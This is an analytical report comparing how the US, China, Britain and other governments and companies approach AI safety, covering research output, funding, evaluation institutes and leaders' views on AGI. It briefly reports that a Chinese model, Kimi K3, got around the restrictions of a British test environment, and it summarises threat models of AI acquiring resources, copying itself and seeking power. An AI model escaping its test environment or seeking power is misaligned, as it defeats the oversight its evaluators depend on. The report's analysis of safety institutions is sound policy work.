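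These replies attack Amodei's motives and terms more than the claim that AI could escape control. Xi had already said in a July speech, translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, that countries must ensure AI "always remains under human control". In a *People's Daily* commentary on the speech, Chen Zhimin quoted this line together with Xi's objection to countries putting their own security above that of others. Zhong's July article and Qing Yuan's in November also show that the official press would discuss loss of control when the argument was not tied to American chip restrictions.

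Still, officials may think the danger less urgent than Amodei does. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on 13 September that put threats to social stability first, especially deepfakes and influence operations, and cyberthreats second. The Straits Times noted that the essay did not mention human extinction. Chen's ministry deals with the threats he listed, so the omission is weaker evidence of what the rest of the government thinks. Another article in the same newspaper, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggested that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Anyone confident that this would work has less reason to fund alignment research, even if they accept that an AI could go rogue.

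Trump's reaction shows that leaders who reject a slowdown don't necessarily doubt the danger. On 13 September he played down the calls for government action, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Less than two weeks later, he and Xi agreed to hold talks about AI risks.

### The US–China talks

The two leaders met in Washington on 24 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the new dialogue would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would cover risks and benefits, and that the governments would also set up a channel for AI incidents. Beijing accepted these talks soon after rejecting Amodei's proposals, which fits the view that it objected mainly to their terms. But trade and military talks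 were going on at the same time, and either side may have wanted an agreement for reasons unrelated to AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, Trump said that they agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the example that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This extended the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

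Most of what is public about the November agreement comes from the American side. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the commitment would work. The commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, so both governments could keep it without doing any alignment research. Use of the incident channel would be better evidence that they fear losing control of AI, because each would have to tell a rival about its own failures.

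## Papers, jobs and grants: where safety research is done and who pays for it

American organisations publish more AI safety papers than Chinese organisations do, even though China publishes far more AI papers overall. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *AI safety* covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and counts an article towards a country if at least one author works there. The United States had 11,829 safety articles and China had 6,772.

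Countries with large AI sectors produce many papers on almost any AI topic, so the table divides each country's total of safety papers by ETO's count of all AI articles from that country in the same years. It covers the nine countries that rank in the top ten on both counts.

| Country | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety papers per 1,000 AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 45 |
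| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 39 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 34 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 77,219 | 32 |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 29 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 42,216 | 25 |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 16 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 15 |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 12 |

The United States published about 1.7 times as many AI safety papers as China. Per thousand AI papers, it published about 3.1 times as many, and China drops from second place to eighth. South Korea published 47,772 AI papers but was not in the top ten for safety, so its rate must be below 20 safety papers per thousand.

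The rates in the table are six-year averages, and they overstate the gap in 2024 because China has been catching up. China's safety output grew by 365% over the period and its total AI output by 119%, so safety's share of Chinese AI research roughly doubled. In the United States, safety output grew by 66% and total AI output by 35%, so the share rose by about a quarter.

American authors also had a larger share of the most-cited safety papers, 30% compared with China's 16%. ETO defines these as the top 10% of each year's papers by citations. About 14% of each country's safety papers reached that group, so this American lead comes almost entirely from publishing more papers. However, American safety papers averaged more citations (48 versus 36).

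ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used an earlier edition of the same data, gave the United States 30% of safety papers from 2018 to 2023. The current figure is 21%, while China's share is 12% in both editions. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that the new edition uses more accurate data on where authors work and a revised classification of research fields. The two editions are therefore not directly comparable, and the lower US share probably doesn't mean that American safety research collapsed in a year.

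### What counts as a safety paper

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research broadly, as work that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with minimal harmful side effects. This includes alignment, monitoring, explainability, unwanted bias and robustness, meaning reliable performance when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or malicious. A paper on helping a driverless car recognise road signs in snow could qualify. ETO's figures therefore include a great deal of work that researchers would have done whatever they thought about AGI.

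Analysts at Georgetown labelled a sample of papers by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier to apply the definition to the rest. ETO describes the results as estimates.

The definition doesn't mention censorship, but it treats illegal behavior by an AI system as unintended, so a paper on stopping a chatbot from producing text that Chinese law bans could count as safety research. ETO doesn't count such papers separately. It also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, where much of the research on content control may appear.

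ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* counts papers on robustness, the study of how attackers can fool AI models and how to defend against them. China has published more of these papers than the United States, 8,984 to 6,064, but they make up a slightly larger share of American AI papers, at 23 per thousand compared with China's 20.

China has more papers in this field than in safety as a whole, so ETO did not classify at least 2,212 of them as safety papers, even though its definition of safety includes work on malicious inputs. One possible reason is that ETO's classification rules count against papers that rely on better benchmark scores to show their value.

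The safety and robustness categories can be added together, but ETO doesn't say how many papers appear in both. The combined total could be from 8,984 to 15,756 for China and from 11,829 to 17,893 for the United States, so either country could have more papers. Per thousand AI papers, however, China would have at most 34, compared with 45 for the United States from safety papers alone. The United States therefore devotes a larger share of its AI research to safety whether or not robustness is included.

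### Narrower counts

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a definition of safety work closer to the one in this comparison. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards. It counted fairness, truthfulness and general reliability separately, which left 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. The largest topics were interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model (657 papers), and training models to be aligned (457). Only 34 papers dealt with AI systems that scheme or deceive.

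Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, after ETO's data ends. The analysis doesn't divide papers by country, so it can't show whether the United States leads on this narrower definition too. It also leaves out work published only as preprints, reports or blog posts, where much safety research appears.

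For China alone, Concordia AI counts papers on frontier safety, such as tests for power-seeking. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites later Concordia figures of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

Chinese output on frontier safety therefore nearly quadrupled in about two years. This may overstate the growth, because single months can be unusual and Concordia may have become better at finding papers. The number of safety papers at the three conferences also roughly doubled worldwide, from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, so China may only have kept pace.

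### The same gap in medicine

If different expectations of AGI caused the gap in safety research, similar gaps should not appear in fields that have nothing to do with AGI. As a rough test, the next table uses ETO's figures to show how much more common each subject was among American AI papers than among Chinese ones from 2019 to 2024.

| Subject | American rate divided by Chinese rate |
|---|---|
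| Safety | 3.1 |
| AI in medicine | 2.5 |
| Autonomy, such as self-driving vehicles | 1.7 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 1.2 |

American AI researchers were also far more likely than Chinese ones to write about medicine, and views on AGI are an unlikely explanation for that. Much of the safety gap may reflect a more general difference. China publishes a very large number of AI papers on other subjects, which lowers its rate in several fields at once. The part of the gap that is specific to safety shrinks to a factor of about 1.25 with medicine as the baseline, or about 1.8 with autonomy as the baseline. Safety still shows the largest gap of the four fields, so expectations about AGI could explain some of it.

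*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) also cautions that a country's share of AI papers is a poor guide to their quality and influence. Counting only highly cited papers partly addresses this problem and shows large differences within China. Tsinghua University produced 145 of the most-cited safety papers, more than any other organisation. That is 37 for every thousand of its most-cited AI papers, compared with 43 at Stanford and 42 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a much larger producer of AI research, had only 16 per thousand.

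Safety makes up more than twice as large a share of highly cited work at Tsinghua as at the Academy, even though the two share a government, a language and a national research culture. China's average of 15 per thousand is a poor guide to its leading university. Large Chinese technology companies also exceed the national average for all papers, with 48 safety papers per thousand at Tencent and 34 at Alibaba.

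### Who has a safety job

Paper counts are a poor substitute for job counts, because a professor may publish a safety paper between other projects and a full-time safety researcher at a company may publish nothing. Counting only the staff of dedicated safety organisations misses most people who write safety papers, since they work elsewhere.

The conference analysis measured the size of that second problem by searching the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 (16%) from 2026. Specialist organisations published more every year, but researchers outside them accounted for most of the growth.

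MATS, a fellowship that trains new safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). This way of counting favoured Mila over companies. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. All of these organisations are based in North America or Britain, but the search covered only a fixed list of organisations and may have missed Chinese groups that someone in Beijing would have included.

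Safety research in China depends heavily on universities. EconoTimes reports that Concordia identified 28 key research groups in 2026, 20 of them at universities, up from 11 groups in its 2024 report. The state-supported Shanghai AI Lab helped write about one in ten of the papers. Nick Corvino, who co-wrote the survey of Beijing students described earlier, argued in an October 2026 essay that China has few established full-time roles for independent safety researchers.

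A headcount of independent safety staff would make China's field look smaller than it is, because it would leave out a Tsinghua professor with several students working on alignment. But the shortage Corvino describes also matters, because a graduate who wants to work on alignment full-time, without joining a company or competing for a university post, has few places to apply in China.

*Dorms for AI Safety*, written by someone who lives between London and Beijing, describes London, San Francisco and perhaps Singapore as hubs for the field and says China has no equivalent. Beijing does have several new safety organisations, but the writer did not see people flocking to them. This is one person's impression, although it fits Corvino's account.

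Job vacancies would show what employers want more directly than papers do, especially if safety posts were counted separately from product posts. Papers give only a rough idea of the balance between safety and other AI work. ETO counted nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, and its national shares imply about 56,000 on AI safety, even though it defines safety broadly. Medicine alone therefore accounted for more than three times as many papers as safety. The difference would probably be larger if it included companies' product work, which often leads to no paper.

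### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, has had an unusually large role in paying for safety research. In the conference analysis, 120 safety papers credited it in their acknowledgements. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. A credit doesn't show how much a funder paid, and many papers list several funders. Still, the 120 papers are only about 5% of those that could be checked, so most conference research on safety did not visibly depend on Open Philanthropy.

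Open Philanthropy's funding choices reflect its own view of AI more than the average view among American researchers. A country where most researchers think AGI is a century away could still develop a safety field if one rich donor disagreed. A small number of worried people who control a lot of money could help explain why North America produces many safety papers even though its researchers' average forecasts for AGI are late.

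Chinese researchers have much less access to this kind of money. Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes, said independent safety researchers had "basically no money". China does have large-scale philanthropy. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data estimate that Chinese charitable organisations received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan went to scientific research. The estimate doesn't show how much of that, if any, went to AI safety.

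Companies gave 77% of the donations and individuals 22%. A wealthy individual with strong opinions about AI can fund an unpopular subject without anyone's permission, whereas a company is more likely to choose causes its customers and the government already approve of. Since 2023, China's charity law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino argues that these rules and the structure of funding favour work inside established institutions.

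Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, which means filing each temporary activity with the authorities and sending the money through the partner's bank account. Even a Chinese researcher who is certain that AGI is five years away and has an American foundation eager to help could have trouble receiving the money.

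Chinese output on frontier safety grew quickly despite these obstacles, so philanthropy can't be essential. University salaries and state-supported laboratories evidently fund much of the work. This funding gives officials and university leaders more influence over which risks people study, and makes it harder for a small group with unusual views to build its own field.

Governments elsewhere have begun to offer grants specifically for this research. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose backers include its Canadian counterpart, companies and philanthropies. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, and its first round of awards came to $10.9 million. These figures are for money announced or awarded, which researchers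 usually spend over several years. The funding is also hard to compare by country, because a foundation helped pay for the American government's programme and the British fund can pay researchers abroad.

### Earlier forecasts, less safety research

Regions whose researchers expect human-level AI sooner devote a smaller share of their AI research to safety. In the 2016 survey, researchers educated in Asia gave the earliest forecasts for HLMI, those educated in North America gave the latest, and those educated in Europe fell in between. The United States and Canada together had about 44 safety papers per thousand AI papers, the four European countries in the first table had 32, and China, India and Japan had 14.

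This is the reverse of the order expected if short timelines were the main cause of safety research. But three regions can be ordered in only six ways, so this exact reversal would occur by chance one time in six. Country totals add little, because the surveys rarely had enough respondents to give reliable forecasts for individual countries.

The two measures also describe different people, because the surveys classified researchers by where they earned their first degree, while ETO uses where they work. Safety papers that Asian-educated researchers wrote at American universities counted towards the American total, so these researchers' forecasts could be one reason for the high American rate. Testing that would require linking each author's forecast to that author's papers, which neither dataset does.

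Singapore is an exception to the regional pattern. It produced 165 of the most-cited safety papers, second in Asia to China's 916 and well ahead of India (100) and South Korea (99). Singapore had too few highly cited AI papers overall to make ETO's top ten, so at least 32 in every thousand of them were about safety, compared with 38 in the United States, 22 in Britain and 15 in China. The surveys put Singapore in the same Asian group as China and India, so a single regional forecast can't explain why its research differs so much from theirs.

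Over time, the relationship between timelines and safety work is the opposite of the one found across regions. Researchers' timelines shortened between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, and safety's share of papers at the leading conferences began to rise soon afterwards. Shorter timelines may have drawn people into safety research, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could have caused both changes by making AGI seem closer and by giving researchers powerful models whose failures they could study.

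The most direct evidence that expectations about AGI affect priorities comes from China. *AI Safety in China #24*, a Concordia newsletter, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted that people could lose control of AGI. The think tank ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought loss of control was unlikely to happen soon. If officials who decide on funding share that view, China could have many researchers who expect AGI early and still spend little on preparing for it.

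## Evaluation institutes: whether governments that expect more build more

Officials' priorities are easiest to see in the public bodies they create to test advanced AI, because these take more commitment than a speech about losing control of AI. An institute needs money, staff and a minister willing to defend it. If expectations drive safety work, the governments that expected the most from AI should have built the largest institutes.

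The table compares ten of these bodies. A dash marks an entry with no firm figure.

| Body | Founded | Budget and staff | Powers over developers | Access to models | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nov 2023 | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | None | Voluntary, often before release | Loss of control, misuse; standards since 2026 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Nov 2023, re-founded June 2025 | About $10m a year | None | Voluntary agreements | Misuse, standards, promotion of industry |
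| EU AI Office | Jan 2024 | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines | Legal right under the AI Act | Loss of control, misuse, standards, promotion of industry |
| Japan | Feb 2024 | – | None | Voluntary | Testing guides, standards |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50m for its host centre, from 2022 | None | Voluntary | Safety research, testing methods |
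| Canada | Nov 2024 | C$50m over five years | None | Voluntary | Safety research, misuse |
| South Korea | Nov 2024 | About 30 staff planned | None | Voluntary | Loss of control, misuse, help for Korean firms |
| India | Jan 2025 | – | None | – | Safety research suited to Indian conditions |
| France | Jan 2025 | Uses staff of existing agencies | None | – | National security risks, support for regulators |
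| China AI Safety and Development Association | Feb 2025 | – | None | Through member laboratories | Frontier risks, international dialogue |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest government body that works only on AI testing and safety research. It gives its budget as £66 million a year, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its total government backing at £360 million. The EU office has more staff, but they also administer the rest of the AI Act and run programmes to help European industry.

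Only the EU gives its testers legal powers, and testers elsewhere depend on companies' goodwill. This has worked well for the British institute, which was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model when the company announced it in April 2026. The institute published its findings six days later. But according to The New York Times, companies do not tell the institute how they train their best models.

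### Britain: a taskforce with a new purpose

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large systems behind chatbots. The announcement was mostly about building British capability and spreading safe AI through the economy. The next month Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak told The New York Times that they said AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound effects on jobs and national security, and that "the pace of development was surprising even to them".

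In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and later sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling on companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. According to its founding document, its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

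The first £100 million was already in place before the Downing Street meeting to which the New York Times traces the institute. People who expected very capable AI changed the purpose of that budget more than they created it. The prime minister was also receptive to them. He wanted Britain to lead the world in something and was about to host a summit on AI safety. The institute's mission of avoiding surprise does not depend on a forecast, either.

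Once an institute exists, it also shapes what its government expects. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, now prime minister, cited a letter from the institute when he told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the letter described self-improvement without human involvement as "a lot closer in recent months" and said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

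Part of the British government's belief in AGI came from its investment in evaluation, so comparing today's official statements with today's budgets would overstate how much that belief caused the investment.

### Washington: standards and industry

The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute one day before Britain announced its own, and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, relaunched it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

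The centre's official remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, begins with its role as industry's main point of contact in government. Its staff test models for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. They also look for hidden back doors in foreign systems, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and work for American dominance of international standards. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), which officials presented in March 2026, lists spreading AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas.

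Brad Carson, president of ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the re-founding as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", though others saw it as a retreat from safety. Tests for dangerous abilities continued. But a remit focused on demonstrable risks leaves little room to prepare for systems that do not exist yet, and Britain gave that preparation as the reason for its own institute.

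Supporters of a bigger American centre give different reasons for wanting one. OpenAI has asked for more money and support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration plans a smaller increase. A NIST budget presentation (2026) proposed raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million to speed up innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance". If Congress agrees, American spending will more than double for reasons that don't require any official to believe that AGI is near.

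Meanwhile the centre has become less independent. The commerce secretary had already invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it when Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to them in June 2026 about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior staff would now answer to the two officials. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that one director lasted only days in April and the next a few months. Some critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

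Some publishing has continued. A NIST news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The centre's budget is also only part of what the US government spends on testing, because the centre's remit is limited to unclassified evaluations and because other agencies, including the National Security Agency, have a role.

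### China's route through standards

China's association, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, links existing organisations such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. It has mainly represented China in international discussions. Chinese scientists also take part in these discussions through Singapore, whose institute published *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a shared list of research priorities. The steering committee included Andrew Yao, Bowen Zhou and two Tsinghua professors, alongside Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

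Inside China, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has done more to set out the government's view of AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. It has published three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the first edition, from 2024, said nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. It reports that the second, from 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

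The committee released the third edition on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the cyberspace regulator guided the work and that its technical centre, a state research academy and companies helped draft the text. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), says the new edition covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement. He sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

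In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report proposing eight further standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. The report mostly covers everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

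China also addresses AI risks through emergency planning. In 2025 a national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese emergency law covers prevention and monitoring as well as response. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" for AI. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development and so had reason to pick out encouraging statements.

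These arrangements serve some of the functions of an evaluation institute. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun, of the academy that helped write the framework, describing three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Chinese regulators can also keep a chatbot off the market, which the British institute cannot do.

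China's weak point is skilled, independent testing of the most capable models. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, told the broadcaster that China urgently needed to build up regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. The British institute tests guardrails every week. Chinese state-affiliated researchers do run some tests. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one think tank found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia, which is not a government body, also runs a platform that monitors frontier risks. In August 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

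Foreign governments have run some of the most detailed public tests of Chinese models. The American centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, which Chinese regulators would also want to know about.

China's choice may reflect beliefs about how to manage AI more than about when AGI will arrive. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Officials with this view would naturally turn first to standards, inspections and emergency plans. Analysts differ on how well this would work. Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, told reporters that central authority might help China respond to a disaster, while Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thought neither China nor the United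 States looked ready for a real loss of control.

### Scoring what governments expected

To test the link across all ten cases, a researcher would first need to score each government's expectations. They could take official documents and leaders' speeches from the two years before an institute opened and give a point for each of the four beliefs set out at the start: that AGI is possible, that it is near, that it is dangerous, and that research or testing would help. Two people should score the texts separately, without knowing the budgets.

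Britain would score three because, before the institute opened, Sunak had mentioned superintelligence, warned of losing control and promised to test for it, though he had given no date. China would also score three if the 2024 framework counts as a government statement, even though its association has nothing like Britain's testing programme. The American score depends on which founding the researcher uses. Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned models that might evade human control, whereas Lutnick's announcement in 2025 expressed little more than a belief in testing. Ursula von der Leyen's very short timeline would add nothing to the EU's score, because she stated it over a year after the AI Office opened.

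Most governments would score similarly, since all ten signed the Bletchley Declaration and eight of them founded their institutes afterwards. Whether they believed AGI was near would distinguish them better, but leaders rarely say when they expect it.

The researcher would then rank the governments by score and by spending, and compare the two with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

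Here d is the difference between a government's two ranks and n is the number of governments. A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Tied ranks need a slightly different calculation. With ten governments, ρ must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the squared differences can add up to at most 58, compared with an average of 165 for two unrelated orders.

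One government could decide the result. Suppose the rankings for expectations and spending match perfectly, except that one government ranks first for expectations and last for spending, as could happen if it has no separate institute budget. Each of the other nine then ranks one place higher for spending than for expectations. The squared differences are 81 for that government and 9 for the others combined, a total of 90, and ρ falls from 1 to 0.45.

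The spending figures can't yet support such a test either. Britain spends about $88 million a year, at the exchange rate The New York Times used, and the United States about $10 million. Canada's commitment works out to roughly $7 million a year. The American and Canadian figures are so close that a different way of counting could reverse their order, and France has no comparable figure because it relies on existing agencies. That leaves three countries, which, like the three regions compared earlier, are too few to rule out chance.

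### Summits, imitation and wealth

The dates in the table suggest another explanation, that international AI meetings prompted governments to create institutes. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. Singapore named its institute during the Seoul summit of May 2024. Canada and South Korea opened theirs within two weeks of the first meeting of an international network of institutes, held in San Francisco that November. India and France announced theirs less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the Chinese association appeared at the summit. Only Japan and the EU do not fit the pattern.

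AGI forecasts would not cluster around summits the way the institutes' openings do. Leaders like to have something to announce at a summit, and a government that wants to join the network of institutes needs an organization to represent it. Summits may have affected only the timing, since Canada budgeted the money seven months before its institute opened. But they could also have led countries whose officials had no strong views on AGI to create small institutes.

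Governments also copied one another. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. This copying makes the ten cases less independent than the formula assumes. If they carried only as much information as six independent cases, ρ would have to reach about 0.89.

Wealth is a weaker alternative explanation, at least for the two best-documented cases. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, yet Britain spends about 70 times as much on its institute relative to the size of its economy. The availability of skilled people may matter more than national income. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the British institute has recruited from it and from OpenAI. The institute offers salaries of up to £145,000 to people who could earn far more in industry.

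### What changed when governments changed

Since the institute opened, Britain has had three prime ministers and a change of ruling party. The institute's research areas still include alignment, control and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves, though some people saw a retreat from concern about AGI when the Labour government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" in February 2025. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

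Part of that money is for technical standards, which brings the British institute closer to its American counterpart. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute proposed to work out better practices with developers, without trying to make them compulsory.

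When Trump replaced Biden, the American centre's budget stayed at around $10 million, but its purpose changed a great deal. The change can be explained by the election but not by American researchers' views of AGI, which did not reverse in those few months. The international network also dropped "safety" from its title and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. British and American testers still run joint tests under the new names.

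## Companies: whether belief in AGI predicts safety effort

Views on AGI vary more among companies than among governments, because companies in the same country often disagree. The next table gives one statement from a leader at each of twelve companies. The American, British and French statements come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Speaker and date | View |
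|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, 2026 | Gives a 90–95% chance that, within ten years, a data centre will hold the equivalent of "a country of geniuses" |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, 2026 | By the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AGI is a "handful of years away" |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang, 2026 | People should take superintelligence seriously and rebuild their other assumptions around it |
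| xAI | Elon Musk, 2025 | AI and robots will replace all jobs |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, May 2026 (leaked) | Continual learning could lead to models that develop their own successors |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tang Jie, 2026 | Recursive self-improvement is a critical route to AGI |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, January 2026 | Developers should keep building AGI despite the fears |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, quoted in 2026 | AGI is multimodal by nature |
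| Alibaba | Wu Yongming, 2025 | AGI is a certainty |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch, 2024 | "I don't believe in AGI" |
| Cohere | Nick Frosst, May 2025 | Today's technology is not enough to reach AGI |

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all expect something like AGI within about ten years. Musk and Wang give no date here but speak of very powerful AI as something that will happen. The Chinese leaders want AGI or think it will come, but none of them says when, so Wu, for example, could expect it in 2030 or 2060. Frosst's remark to The New York Times is only about current methods.

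### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent nine companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

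The table shows the overall scores and the grades for two of the areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, and "current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, accidents and military use. The last column counts papers from 2023 to May 2026 that are relevant to extreme risks.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Outside testers before release | Safety papers |
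|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | British institute | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | British and American institutes, five other groups | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | At least three groups | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Eight groups | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | None | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | None known | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | None named | 0 |
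| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | None known | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | None known | 0 |

Even the leading companies got no higher than a D+ for preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Outside testing was also limited, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave testers at most three weeks of continuous access, and OpenAI's testers finished only after many of its staff were already using the model.

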